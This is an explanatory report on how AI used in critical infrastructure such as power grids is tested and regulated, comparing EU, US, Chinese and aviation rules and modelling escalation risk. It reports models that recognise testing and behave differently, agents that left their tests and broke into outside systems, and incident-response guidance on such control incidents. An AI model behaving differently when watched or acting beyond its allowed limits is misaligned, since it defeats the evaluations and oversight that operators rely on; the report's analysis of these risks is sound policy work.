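A research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI aims to combine a formal definition of safety, a model of the world and a program that proves the AI satisfies the definition. Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative, and say elsewhere that this one covers only three of the eight steps. Proof is more useful today for checking what an AI system produces than for checking the system itself. If a language model writes a control program for a substation, engineers can check the program with conventional tools without trusting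 the model.

Benchmark evaluation measures how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks. It is a good way to compare two models or to notice that an update has made one worse. It is much less useful for detecting rare failures. If a model gave no unsafe answers to 1,000 questions, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be 0.3%, even if the questions were a random sample of real work. At 150 recommendations a day, that rate would mean about 164 unsafe ones a year.

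Benchmark questions are seldom a random sample of real work, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that typical AI benchmarks do not count as statistically valid tests. A model may have seen similar questions in training. Developers have also reported that some recent models can tell when someone is testing them, and a model that behaves differently in tests breaks the assumption behind the 3/n rule. A utility could build a useful benchmark from its own past switching requests and withhold those requests from the supplier.

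In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If they succeed even once, they have proved that the failure is possible. An expert may need only an afternoon to find a failure that would occur once in ten million ordinary requests. But if the experts find nothing, they may have tried the wrong things, and no formula converts their effort into a limit on the failure rate, as 3/n does for n random tests without a failure.

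Even if all 122 of its test runs in July 2026 had gone well, the UK's AI Security Institute could have ruled out only failure rates above about 2.5%, and only for the tasks and settings it tested. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that random testing, red-teaming and robustness checks give "very low confidence" by the standards of critical systems. They want better theories for inferring the claim an operator needs from what testers measured, such as a benchmark score.

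### Whether AI evaluation has lowered safety standards

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using the vocabulary of safety engineering without its standards. Their paper is mainly about military AI, but they argue that military standards influence civilian ones, so weak thresholds could spread to systems such as power grids.

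Khlaaf and Myers West's best example is the safety case. In conventional engineering, society or a regulator first decides how much risk to accept, and the safety case then shows that a system stays within that limit. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by using a safety case to set the target. They also criticize claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" for leaving the term undefined and giving no probability. By comparison, SIL 2 requires a protective function to work at least 99 times in 100. They make a similar complaint about red-teaming, which in computer security meant staging an attack to see whether an organisation could detect and respond to it.

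Khlaaf and Myers West take their view of who should set the limit on risk from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risk, and the public and its institutions should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now both estimate the risk and decide what is acceptable, while having a commercial interest in the answer.

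The paper makes a good case that the thresholds are missing. Its stronger claim, that AI developers have lowered established thresholds, is harder to support because companies rarely state a failure rate to compare with an older limit. A utility would clearly lower the standard if it replaced a SIL 2 protection system with a language model that had only passed a red-team exercise. But few utilities seem to let AI control equipment directly, and the paper gives no example of such a replacement on a power grid.

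The usual objection is that the older methods cannot be applied unchanged to general-purpose models. Bloomfield and Rushby, safety engineers with no stake in AI companies' products, accept much of this. They agree that it is hard to analyse hazards when the use is unknown, and to verify a learned model that nobody understands in detail. They propose working through the eight steps for a few representative uses, which would at least show whether the available tests are anywhere near good enough.

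The reply is weaker for critical infrastructure. A tool that recommends which breaker to open has one purpose, in one control room, with trained users, even if it is built on a general-purpose language model. The utility can state the hazards and an acceptable failure rate for that tool. If the model can't meet that rate alone, the utility can add a guard that does, or not use the model for the task.

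The two pairs disagree more directly about comparing AI with people. Bloomfield and Rushby think that human performance can help in estimating a tolerable failure rate, although the public may expect more of machines. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a threshold for safety-critical systems because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their argument is stronger for infrastructure, because a shared model could make the same mistake everywhere at once, which human operators with the same average error rate would seldom do.

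The newer evaluations can still reveal hazards that conventional analysis would miss. In 2025, a safety engineer at an electricity company would hardly have worried about a software company's research agent, since it had no connection to the grid. After the British tests and the breaches of 2026, engineers can include in step 3 the possibility that an outside agent enters their systems without being instructed to.

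## What laws and standards require of operators and suppliers

Suppose an electricity company wants to give its operators an AI assistant in December 2026 that recommends which breakers to open. No rule in the EU, the United States or China seems to require an outside body to test the assistant first. An aircraft maker that wanted to put similar software in a cockpit would have to satisfy a regulator before the aircraft could carry passengers.

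The electricity company would still have legal duties. Some come from rules about AI products, although these mostly bind suppliers. Others come from infrastructure rules, which bind operators whatever software they use.

### The EU's AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. Point 2 of Annex III, on critical infrastructure, includes in that group AI systems that suppliers intend as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

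It is hard to tell which grid tools are safety components. The 2024 text defines a safety component as something that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to include a dispatch model that could black out a city. However, the preamble describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but that it does not need in order to function, such as a water-pressure monitor. A grid may well need its dispatch model to function, in which case the model would not fit that description. The preamble guides courts but does not bind them, so a supplier could argue that the Act leaves out some of the most consequential tools.

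A listed system is also exempt from the high-risk duties if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence decisions. The supplier judges whether its system qualifies and must document that judgement. Software that sorts alarms by time might qualify, but an assistant that tells an operator which breaker to open should not.

Point 2 leaves out several systems from the six scenarios. It does not mention payments, and the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes fraud detection, so a shared fraud model that declined every card would not be high-risk. The preamble also excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, which probably leaves out automated defences that react to each other. The Act does not apply at all to AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, but it can still apply to a telephone company's AI that manages both civilian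 and military traffic.

Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, make the system record events automatically, and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act sets no failure rate. The supplier must document all this in a technical file. The operator must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

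For critical infrastructure, suppliers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, through a procedure called internal control. They check their own quality system and technical file, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the product. No outside body takes part, although some biometric systems require one. National authorities can inspect the file later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If an authority first inspects the file after a blackout, a penalty for a bad hazard analysis comes too late to prevent the damage.

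A utility also legally becomes a supplier if it turns a general-purpose language model into a high-risk control-room tool. It then takes on the supplier's duties, so the company that knows the grid is responsible for the hazard analysis.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards for suppliers were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Grid equipment can stay in service for 20 years, so a controller sold in November 2027 could remain exempt until the late 2040s. A newer system needs a new assessment after a change that affects compliance, unless the supplier planned for that change in the original assessment. A supplier that updates its model every three months therefore has a reason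 to describe its planned changes broadly.

The supplier also has to report serious incidents, within two days for a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure and usually within 15 days for others. A blackout like Spain's, which was mostly over by the next morning, might not count as irreversible.

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing "in real world conditions". It is unclear whether the exemption applies when an agent being tested leaves its test and breaks into a live website.

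### European duties on operators

Other EU laws regulate companies rather than products. The NIS2 directive on network security applies to most medium-sized and large companies in energy, transport, banking, water, health and digital infrastructure. These companies must manage cyber risks, including those from their suppliers, and send national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. They must then send a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within about a month.

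In the early warning, the company must state, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the effects could cross a border. This is directly relevant to premise 3, because the company must give an opinion about a possible attack at the point when it has the least evidence.

A companion directive on the resilience of critical entities covers physical hazards and accidents as well as sabotage. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify the companies it applies to, and each company has nine months from being notified to assess its risks. Neither directive sets a test for AI, so a company has to consider an AI assistant along with its other risks, and may overlook it.

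A separate regulation, DORA, has applied to financial companies since January 2025. It lets European supervisors directly oversee technology suppliers that many banks depend on. Of these laws, it comes closest to addressing a common-cause failure, because a supervisor can assess how much the whole sector depends on one supplier.

### American grid standards and state law

The American grid has had mandatory reliability standards since 2007, because of the 2003 blackout. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves and enforces them. The standards cover the high-voltage grid, while the states regulate most local distribution.

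These standards mostly concern what the company does, whichever software it uses. For example, transmission operators must assess the state of the network at least every 30 minutes and staff the control room with certified people. Mondaq asks whether a violation caused by an AI system would bring the same penalties as one caused by human error. The standards bind the company, so blaming the software is unlikely to be a complete defence. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation, but NERC considers whether the company had a compliance programme, reported the violation itself and cooperated. Good assurance records might therefore reduce the fine.

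NERC's cybersecurity standards focus on equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. An AI controller that disconnects customers clearly qualifies, but a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand probably does not. Whether an assistant that recommends switching actions qualifies is debatable, since a person has to act on its advice.

For equipment that does qualify, Mondaq points out that the requirements on access, changes and vulnerabilities may be hard to meet if a supplier updates its model often. At the most important control centres, operators have to test changes before installing them. That test is meant to confirm that the required security controls still work, so a new model could pass and still underestimate evening demand by 3%.

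Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act mainly limits the state's power to restrict private computing, but it also sets rules for critical infrastructure that an AI system controls wholly or partly. The company that deploys the system must write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognized framework such as NIST's. It may write the policy after deploying the system, and a plan already prepared under federal requirements is enough. The law does not require anyone to approve the policy or test the AI before it takes control.

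Arizona's inquiry places no requirements on how utilities use AI. Mondaq reported that the state's commission planned a workshop for October 2026. The inquiry could be a useful first step, because a regulator would struggle to write sensible evidence requirements without knowing which models advise people and which ones control equipment.

### Federal advice on AI in infrastructure

According to Mondaq, a 2023 executive order prompted federal agencies to impose safety and security requirements on AI in critical infrastructure, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. A new order in June 2026 focused on cyber defence, including a clearinghouse for infrastructure operators. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that few guardrails have emerged and that adding them later may be prohibitively expensive.

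The 2025 principles from CISA and its partners contain the most detailed advice for operators. They recommend testing an AI system first away from live equipment, then with real hardware, and only then in production. They also advise operators to set performance thresholds below which the process returns to conventional automation.

CISA wants operators to get the rest of the evidence from suppliers through contracts. A supplier should disclose where its product uses AI and where the model runs, let the operator switch AI features off, and warn customers if it finds that the AI can give improper advice. The principles don't oblige suppliers to agree to these terms. A large utility may be able to insist on them, but a small water company that buys the same controller probably can't.

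*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for a profile that would apply its general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure, covering both office computers and industrial control systems. ANSI (2026), the body that coordinates American standards, lists examples including AI that degrades gracefully in bad conditions while alerting its human supervisors. In the April note, NIST invites infrastructure companies and others to help write the profile, so it doesn't yet give operators a test to pass. A finished profile would still be voluntary, but could gain legal force indirectly through laws like Montana's.

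Other federal work deals mainly with security. A December 2025 NIST draft covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI (Mondaq, *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*). In spring 2026, five allied countries advised infrastructure and defence organisations to introduce AI agents gradually, with human oversight and clear accountability (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). The Energy Department is funding test beds, including one that simulates energy infrastructure to see how AI performs in realistic conditions and under attack (Executive Gov). The test beds could produce useful evidence, but they are research projects, not a stage of approval.

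### The practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which CISA, NIST and the NSA issued together on 16 October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident can qualify without harming anyone outside the company. The document separately defines a near-miss as a case in which such an incident was foreseeable or imminent but did not happen.

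The agencies exclude actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This makes sense for deciding what to fix, but the victim of an intrusion can rarely tell at first whether an attacker caused the agent's actions.

Before a training run or test, the company should assess the risks, and its leaders should be satisfied with them. The agencies recommend restricting network access, where possible to a list of approved addresses, and designing security on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the later steps:

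- Companies should keep logs that the agent cannot alter, with enough detail to reconstruct what it did.
- People should verify the key facts of an incident, with a cross-check by models from outside the agent's own family. This is a sensible precaution, since related models tend to make the same mistakes.
- Before restarting, the company should show that its new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.
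- The company should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and share timelines with their investigators.
- After meeting its legal duties to report, it should voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about incidents and near-misses.

These steps address problems OpenAI had in 2026, such as its 30-day delay in telling Australia. National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, and that the definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. A company that ignored the practices might then find it harder to defend itself if a victim sues.

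The binding law is narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in imminent danger. But a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it probably would not have qualified on that ground.

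TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* gives the main criticism, from an executive at the security company Mitiga. He counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorized agent actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which involved actions that reached outside parties. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so they were not the practices' main audience. He also objects that the monitoring advice omits accounts and access tokens, which deployed agents use for much of their work. His company sells security services to potential victims, but his point about the audience is correct. A utility can keep its own record of what each account did, and an outside agent would struggle to alter that record if the utility stored it separately.

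NIST may fill some of the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its general incident-response guide and is considering a section on AI malfunctions and unintended actions. That could help a utility whose own AI assistant malfunctions without being attacked.

### China's rules

China regulates infrastructure operators' security more strictly than the reliability of the AI they use. The 2021 Regulations on the Security Protection of Critical Information Infrastructure cover important networks in sectors such as energy, transport, water, finance and telecommunications. Operators must test their security and assess their risks at least once a year, either themselves or through a hired firm, and fix any problems they find. They should prefer "secure and trustworthy" products, and purchases that may affect national security need a security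 review. The regulations don't require operators to show how often an AI model's advice is wrong.

China's rules on power monitoring systems, which took effect in January 2025, add a safeguard for the grid by requiring companies to separate production-control networks from management networks with special isolation devices. An AI agent that entered a utility's management network should have difficulty reaching the circuit breakers. The rules protect against both people and software, so they do not need to define AI.

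China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require more of suppliers, including security assessments for some services. But they apply to services for the public and expressly exclude organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they do not cover a control-room assistant. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and supervision of AI risks but gives operators no specific test to meet.

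The closest Chinese text to CISA's advice is the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024. It advises users in critical sectors not to rely completely on AI decisions, to record when people reject them, and to be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional systems. If operators followed it, their records of rejected decisions would show whether people were still checking the AI.

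Under measures in force since November 2025, China requires operators of critical information infrastructure to report relatively serious incidents within an hour. The definition of an incident includes software faults and human mistakes as well as attacks, so operators can't wait to identify the cause before reporting.

### How aviation treats machine learning

A regulator approves an aircraft's design before the aircraft enters commercial service. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the maker has to trace each part of the program to a requirement and show that its tests exercised every decision in the code. It also has to justify to the regulator its claim that the whole function meets the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures.

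The usual coverage test, which measures how much of the code the tests run, is almost meaningless for a neural network. Its code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions with different weights, so a handful of inputs may run every line while testing little of the behaviour that the weights produce.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute called learning assurance. The maker has to define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that the training and test data represent them. For a system that recognizes runways, the conditions might include rain, low sun, snow and worn markings. The maker also has to give evidence that the model performs well on data it has not seen. The aircraft should detect when it has left the defined conditions. EASA's 2024 guidance does not cover models that keep learning in service.

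EASA's guidance separates AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with a person, and more advanced automation, and it covers only the first two. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Even in this strict regime, EASA began with limited uses and models that do not change after training, and it has not found a way to certify a general-purpose language model for flight control.

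A grid operator could adopt much of this. It could specify the temperatures, demand levels and line outages for which its forecasting model is valid, and switch to an older method when conditions fall outside them. It could also refuse an update until the supplier had repeated the tests. Aviation has an advantage because a regulator can ground an aircraft until the evidence is ready, but no one can shut down a national grid to wait for it.

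### Technical standards and SAFERai.power

Existing technical standards do not give operators a ready-made test for AI. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI technologies by whether existing safety standards can cover them fully, with additional measures, or not at all, but it contains no requirements. An organisation can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 for how it manages AI, but the certificate doesn't show that a particular model is safe.

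CISA acknowledges that current international AI standards are mostly for office technology. It suggests several standards from the European standards body ETSI, but these deal with cybersecurity, so a model can meet all of them and still give a wrong forecast.

EPRI, the electricity research institute, is trying to write something more useful through an initiative called SAFERai.power. According to T&D World, the initiative will produce a framework that sorts AI uses into tiers and lists their failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails. It will also produce an open-source toolkit for assessing risks, and separate templates for suppliers and utilities to document them. Separate templates make sense because neither side has all the information.

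For the breaker assistant, the supplier might document which models it uses and how it tests updates. The utility might document which lines the assistant can affect, who approves its advice and what happens if the advice is wrong. If the assistant were in a higher tier, it could need stronger evidence than a tool that summarizes maintenance reports. T&D World mentions no maximum failure rate for any tier. Without one, a utility could complete the templates and still not know whether the assistant was reliable enough.

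The founding members include NERC, two regional grid operators, many large utilities, Microsoft and Nvidia. NERC could later turn a successful template into a mandatory standard. The published list does not include Siemens, GE Vernova or Hitachi Energy, which make much of the software and equipment that utilities use to control grids. It would be better if someone other than Microsoft and Nvidia set the pass mark, because they will help write a test for an industry that buys their products.

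### The rules compared

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule or initiative | Who must comply | Evidence | Who checks it | When it applies | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Suppliers, with some duties for operators | Risk management, technical file, logs | The supplier; authorities can inspect later | From 2 December 2027 | One product |
| EU network-security and resilience directives | Operators | Risk assessments, protective measures, incident reports | National authorities | Now, with some resilience duties starting in 2027 | Whole company |
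| US grid standards | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | Records of compliance with operating and security rules | NERC and regional bodies, through audits | Since 2007 | Whole sector |
| CISA's principles | Nobody | Test results, supplier disclosures, monitoring | The operator | Since December 2025 | AI in operational technology |
| NIST's infrastructure profile | Nobody | Not settled | Not settled | In development | All critical infrastructure |
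| US practices on control incidents | Nobody | Risk assessments, logs, proof that controls work before a restart | The developer, ideally with outside auditors | Since October 2026 | Training and testing of capable agents |
| Montana's law | Companies that deploy AI to control infrastructure | A risk-management policy | No approval in advance | Since 2025 | Each deployed system |
| Arizona's inquiry | Nobody, as regards how they use AI | Answers about how utilities use AI | The state commission | Opened in 2026 | Electric, gas and water companies |
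| China's infrastructure regulations | Operators | Annual security test and risk assessment | The operator or a hired firm, under state supervision | Since 2021 | Whole company |
| European aviation rules | Aircraft and equipment makers | Requirements, design records, tests, failure probabilities | The regulator, before approval | Now; detailed AI specifications proposed in 2025 | One product or design |
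| SAFERai.power | Nobody | Risk templates from suppliers and utilities | Not settled | In development | AI uses in electricity |

For the grid, the biggest gap is AI that gives advice, which is how most AI enters a control room. The breaker assistant could fall outside the EU's high-risk category if its supplier successfully argued that it isn't a safety component. NERC's cybersecurity standards might not cover it either, because a person operates the equipment. China's generative AI measures exclude it because the public doesn't use it. A company that let the same model operate the breakers directly would face more rules, even though an operator with seconds to decide may follow the model's advice anyway.

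Most rules also apply to one product or one company at a time. American grid standards do require regional coordinators to review planned outages, which should stop two companies from disconnecting neighbouring lines at once. But no rule seems to require anyone to count how many utilities depend on the same model. Each utility could produce good evidence about its own assistant without learning that 50 others would make the same mistake on the same evening.

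When an AI agent enters a utility's systems from outside, the utility's duties concern its own defences. The developer's duties depend heavily on where the developer operates and whether anyone is hurt. In the United States, the guidance that best fits the 2026 breaches is voluntary. If the utility is in another country, its government may have no authority over the developer.

Reporting deadlines also differ widely. Chinese infrastructure operators have an hour to report an incident, European ones have a day, and Californian AI developers have up to 15 days for the incidents that the state law covers. All these deadlines depend on somebody noticing the incident, and OpenAI took 53 days to notice what its agent had done in Australia.

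## How far requirements would lower the risk

Most requirements cover a single product or company, so they should mainly make failures rarer. They would do less to keep a failure from spreading or from looking like an attack, and almost nothing to stop a government from escalating.

### What a product requirement can change

Product requirements have their greatest effect on premise 1. A supplier that has to analyse hazards and add a guard will find some faults it would otherwise have left in its product. But it will find few faults that nobody anticipated, and a rule for grid products doesn't apply to a software company's research agent.

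Requirements can also help keep a failure from becoming national (premise 2). A rule can cap how many customers a system may disconnect at once, or require a supplier to send each update to a few customers first. But whether a failure becomes national also depends on factors outside the product: how much spare capacity the grid has that day and how many other companies run the same model.

Requirements would help with premise 3 mainly by producing good logs, which help investigators rule out an attack. However, success with premise 1 makes premise 3 harder to address. If requirements halve the number of accidents and attacks stay as common as before, any given blackout is more likely to be an attack. In the earlier crisis example, the odds of an attack would rise from 1:3 to 2:3, so an official should start at 40% instead of 25%. The extra suspicion is reasonable, but officials would also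 apply it to the remaining accidents.

Requirements could barely affect premise 4. A minister who believes a rival has attacked will think about both countries' forces, not the supplier's technical file. At most, a system that recovers quickly might relieve some of the public pressure to respond.

Thapa and colleagues propose five criteria for judging AI in infrastructure, which follow the same pattern. Supply chain control helps with premises 1 and 2, and fast containment helps with premise 2. Understandable output and practised incident response help with premise 3. Resistance to attack mostly concerns sabotage, which the premises don't cover. None of the five directly addresses premise 4. Thapa and colleagues also think the most effective defences are rarely changes to the model alone.

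### An invented comparison

Every number in this example is invented. AI causes one national failure a decade in a country, or 0.1 a year. In peacetime the government misreads 5% of these failures as hostile and escalates after 2% of those, which gives 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001 escalations a year. In a crisis it misreads 60% and escalates after 20% of those, which gives 0.012 a year, or 120 times as many.

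If crises fill 2% of the time, about a week a year, the total is:

0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.012 = 0.000338 escalations a year

That is about once every 3,000 years, and crises account for 71% of the risk. Using yearly averages for misreading (6.1%) and escalation (2.4%) would give about 0.00014, less than half the true figure, because the two rates rise together.

| Change | Escalations per 10,000 years | Reduction |
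|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | None |
| Half as many failures at all times | 1.7 | 50% |
| Half as many failures, but only in peacetime | 2.9 | 14% |
| Half as much misreading in crises | 2.2 | 36% |
| Half as many failures at all times, and half as much misreading in crises | 1.1 | 68% |

Halving failures would lower the risk more than halving misreading in crises, because it would also help during the 98% of the time when there is no crisis. But requirements may prevent fewer failures in a crisis, since suppliers test their models mostly on ordinary days and models tend to do worst on unusual ones. If the improvement disappeared in a crisis, the risk would fall by only 14%. Suppliers should therefore also test with foreign connections cut, staff missing and demand at unusual levels.

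Extra suspicion of the remaining failures would also make the reduction in risk smaller. If halving the failures raised the rate of misreading in crises from 60% to 75%, the risk would fall by 41% instead of 50%.

Cost could reverse the ranking, because halving failures might mean testing thousands of products, while halving misreadings during crises might only require better procedures for a few dozen officials and quick access to logs.

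Halving failures would also prevent one national outage every 20 years. The 2003 blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion, so preventing an outage of that size every 20 years is worth $200 million to $500 million a year. In this example, the lower risk of escalation is worth more than that only if an average escalation costs over $1.2 trillion, using the low estimate, or $3 trillion, using the high one. Sanctions would cost far less and a war between nuclear powers could cost far more, so which benefit is larger depends on how often escalation goes beyond sanctions.

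### Why nobody knows the real values

The ranking depends on the invented numbers. If the government misread only 20% of failures in a crisis and escalated after 5% of those, crises would account for 17% of the risk, and halving misreading during crises would remove about 8% of the risk.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) explains why better risk estimates are hard to get. Only a handful of crises since 1945 have made the use of nuclear weapons even remotely plausible, so forecasters have too few cases to check their judgement against. AI failures in infrastructure are even less well documented, with no confirmed national case.

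The closest published model concerns missile warnings. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to an outcome. They assumed that the United States and Russia each wait for two kinds of sensor to indicate an attack when tension between them is low, but that one is enough in a crisis. Officials investigating a blackout might likewise require less evidence of an attack during a crisis.

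Barrett and colleagues took the rate of false alarms from public American records for 1977 to 1983. They had no such record of how often leaders would launch missiles in response, so they used ranges of possible values. Their median estimate was about a 0.9% chance of inadvertent nuclear war each year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold difference. A model of infrastructure failures would start with less data.

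Such models can still help people choose between measures. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that the method can uncover paths to disaster that would otherwise go unnoticed, though it is much harder to apply to nuclear deterrence than to a power plant. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Barrett and colleagues tested the effects of keeping each country's missile submarines further from the other's border and of lowering alert levels for part of the time. Neither measure makes false alarms rarer, but both reduced the modelled risk by giving leaders more time or making them slower to conclude that an attack has begun. The institute cautions against recommending the measures before checking how they affect other risks, including deliberate war.

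### When every company buys the approved system

A regulator that approves AI suppliers one at a time can miss the risk of many operators depending on the same system. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented policy that lets a critical sector use an AI system once its supplier has met the safety documentation requirements. Approval makes that supplier attractive, so many operators choose it, and one fault then hits the whole sector at once. Each approval is sound by itself, but nobody asks how many operators now depend on the system or what they would do without it.

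Le and colleagues have no data on how often this happens, but it is plausible. Small suppliers may not be able to afford approval, and cautious buyers prefer products that a regulator has already accepted.

A requirement could therefore make each product safer and a national failure more likely. Suppose 50 utilities buy from ten suppliers with five customers each, and each supplier's system has a serious fault once in 20 years. A fault then occurs somewhere every two years and affects five utilities. If a new approval rule makes systems twice as reliable, but only one supplier can afford to comply, that supplier's system fails once in 40 years and the failure affects all 50 utilities. The average utility has half as many failures, but a country that used to have only local failures now has a national one every 40 years.

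Le and colleagues propose fallback capacity, several suppliers, plans for returning to an earlier version, and sector-wide stress tests. They think stricter documentation from each supplier would do little, since even perfect documents don't create a fallback. They are right that documentation wouldn't limit the size of a failure, but better documentation could still make the shared fault less likely.

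*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that individual companies can neither see such a dependency themselves nor remove it with their own controls. Someone has to look at the sector as a whole, and financial regulators have gone furthest in doing this. The EU already oversees technology suppliers that many banks share, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) expected Britain to designate the main AI suppliers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. The same paper points out that regulators' tools for keeping the financial system stable focus on human failure, not on AI agents reacting to one another.

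An electricity regulator could start by asking every utility which models it uses and how long it could operate without them. The regulator could then run a stress test simulating a widely used model that underestimates demand everywhere, and see which control room operators notice.

### American grid standards since 2007

The United States has already tried making infrastructure companies prove that they follow safety rules. The task force that investigated the 2003 blackout listed unclear and non-mandatory standards among the blackout's causes, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 3*. Congress made the standards mandatory in 2005, according to *Reliability News No. 4*.

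People who know the system well disagree about whether the reliability standards have worked. Power Magazine's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?* cites a NERC measure of transmission failures that cut off customers for reasons other than weather. NERC judged in 2016 that this measure was improving. The energy lawyer Steve Huntoon concludes that the standards have had "little measurable impact" and could prevent relatively few outages. Both writers have some interest in the answer. The article's writer advises companies on services related to the standards, and Huntoon has represented large energy companies that have to follow them.

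Their conclusions are partly compatible. Most power cuts start on local lines, which the standards don't cover, so the standards could work well and still change little for the average customer. The standards were meant mainly to prevent another blackout like the one in 2003, and such blackouts are too rare to show a trend quickly.

McAllister and Dawson (2010), in *Restoring Faith in the Bulk-Power System*, gave an early favourable verdict, noting that no outage like those of 1965, 1977 and 2003 had yet occurred when a company was in full compliance. But if such outages came at random about once every 19 years, there was an 85% chance of seeing none in the first three years anyway. The "full compliance" condition also makes the claim hard to disprove, because the standards contain so many requirements that investigators will usually find a violation after a large failure. In September 2011,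 a technician's mistake at an Arizona substation started a cascade that cut power to about 2.7 million customers. Investigators found poor planning and operators who could not see what was happening on neighbouring networks, much as in 2003. Several organisations later paid penalties.

Trees growing into power lines helped cause the 2003 blackout, and the rule on keeping them clear of the lines is the clearest success. A NERC chart reproduced in Electric Energy Online shows a downward trend in outages caused by vegetation. The trend doesn't prove that the rule caused the improvement, but a rule should work best on a problem like this, where the cause is well known and an inspector can measure the distance between a branch and a wire. An inspector can't measure an AI assistant's judgement that way, so requirements for AI are more likely to succeed where they cover things that are as easy to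 check, such as whether the company keeps the logs, whether the supplier sends updates to a few customers first, and whether operators have run the system by hand this year.

### The 737 MAX and approval by the maker

The Boeing 737 MAX had to meet much stricter rules than grid software does, and it still crashed twice, partly because the FAA delegated design checks to Boeing's own employees, as American law allows. The FAA lacks the staff and detailed knowledge to check everything itself, and a regulator of AI would have the same problem.

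The software that caused the crashes could originally move the aircraft's horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by 0.6 degrees at a time. During development, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and had the software operate at low speeds as well. An international panel of regulators later found that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently.

Boeing had also assumed that pilots would counter a malfunction within about four seconds, though one of its own test pilots had once taken more than ten. Its simulator tests left out the other alarms that a broken sensor would set off, and the crews who died had to deal with those alarms at the same time as the malfunction.

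A supplier of grid AI could easily repeat both mistakes. It might assess an assistant that only ranks alarms, then add switching advice in an update and describe the change as minor. It might also test how operators handle one bad recommendation in a quiet room, although in a storm they would be dealing with forty alarms. Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers of infrastructure AI assess their own products, so they face a weaker outside check than Boeing did, and that check failed to prevent Boeing's mistakes.

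The FAA had the authority to stop Boeing's aircraft, but before the first crash it did not have an accurate understanding of the design. It could have refused approval, and it eventually grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Boeing's delegated oversight therefore doesn't fit well in the category Le and colleagues give it, an "enforcement gap", in which a violation is visible but nobody has the authority to act. Giving the regulator more power to punish would not have corrected its understanding of the design, but engineers who understood the software and did not depend on Boeing for their careers might have.

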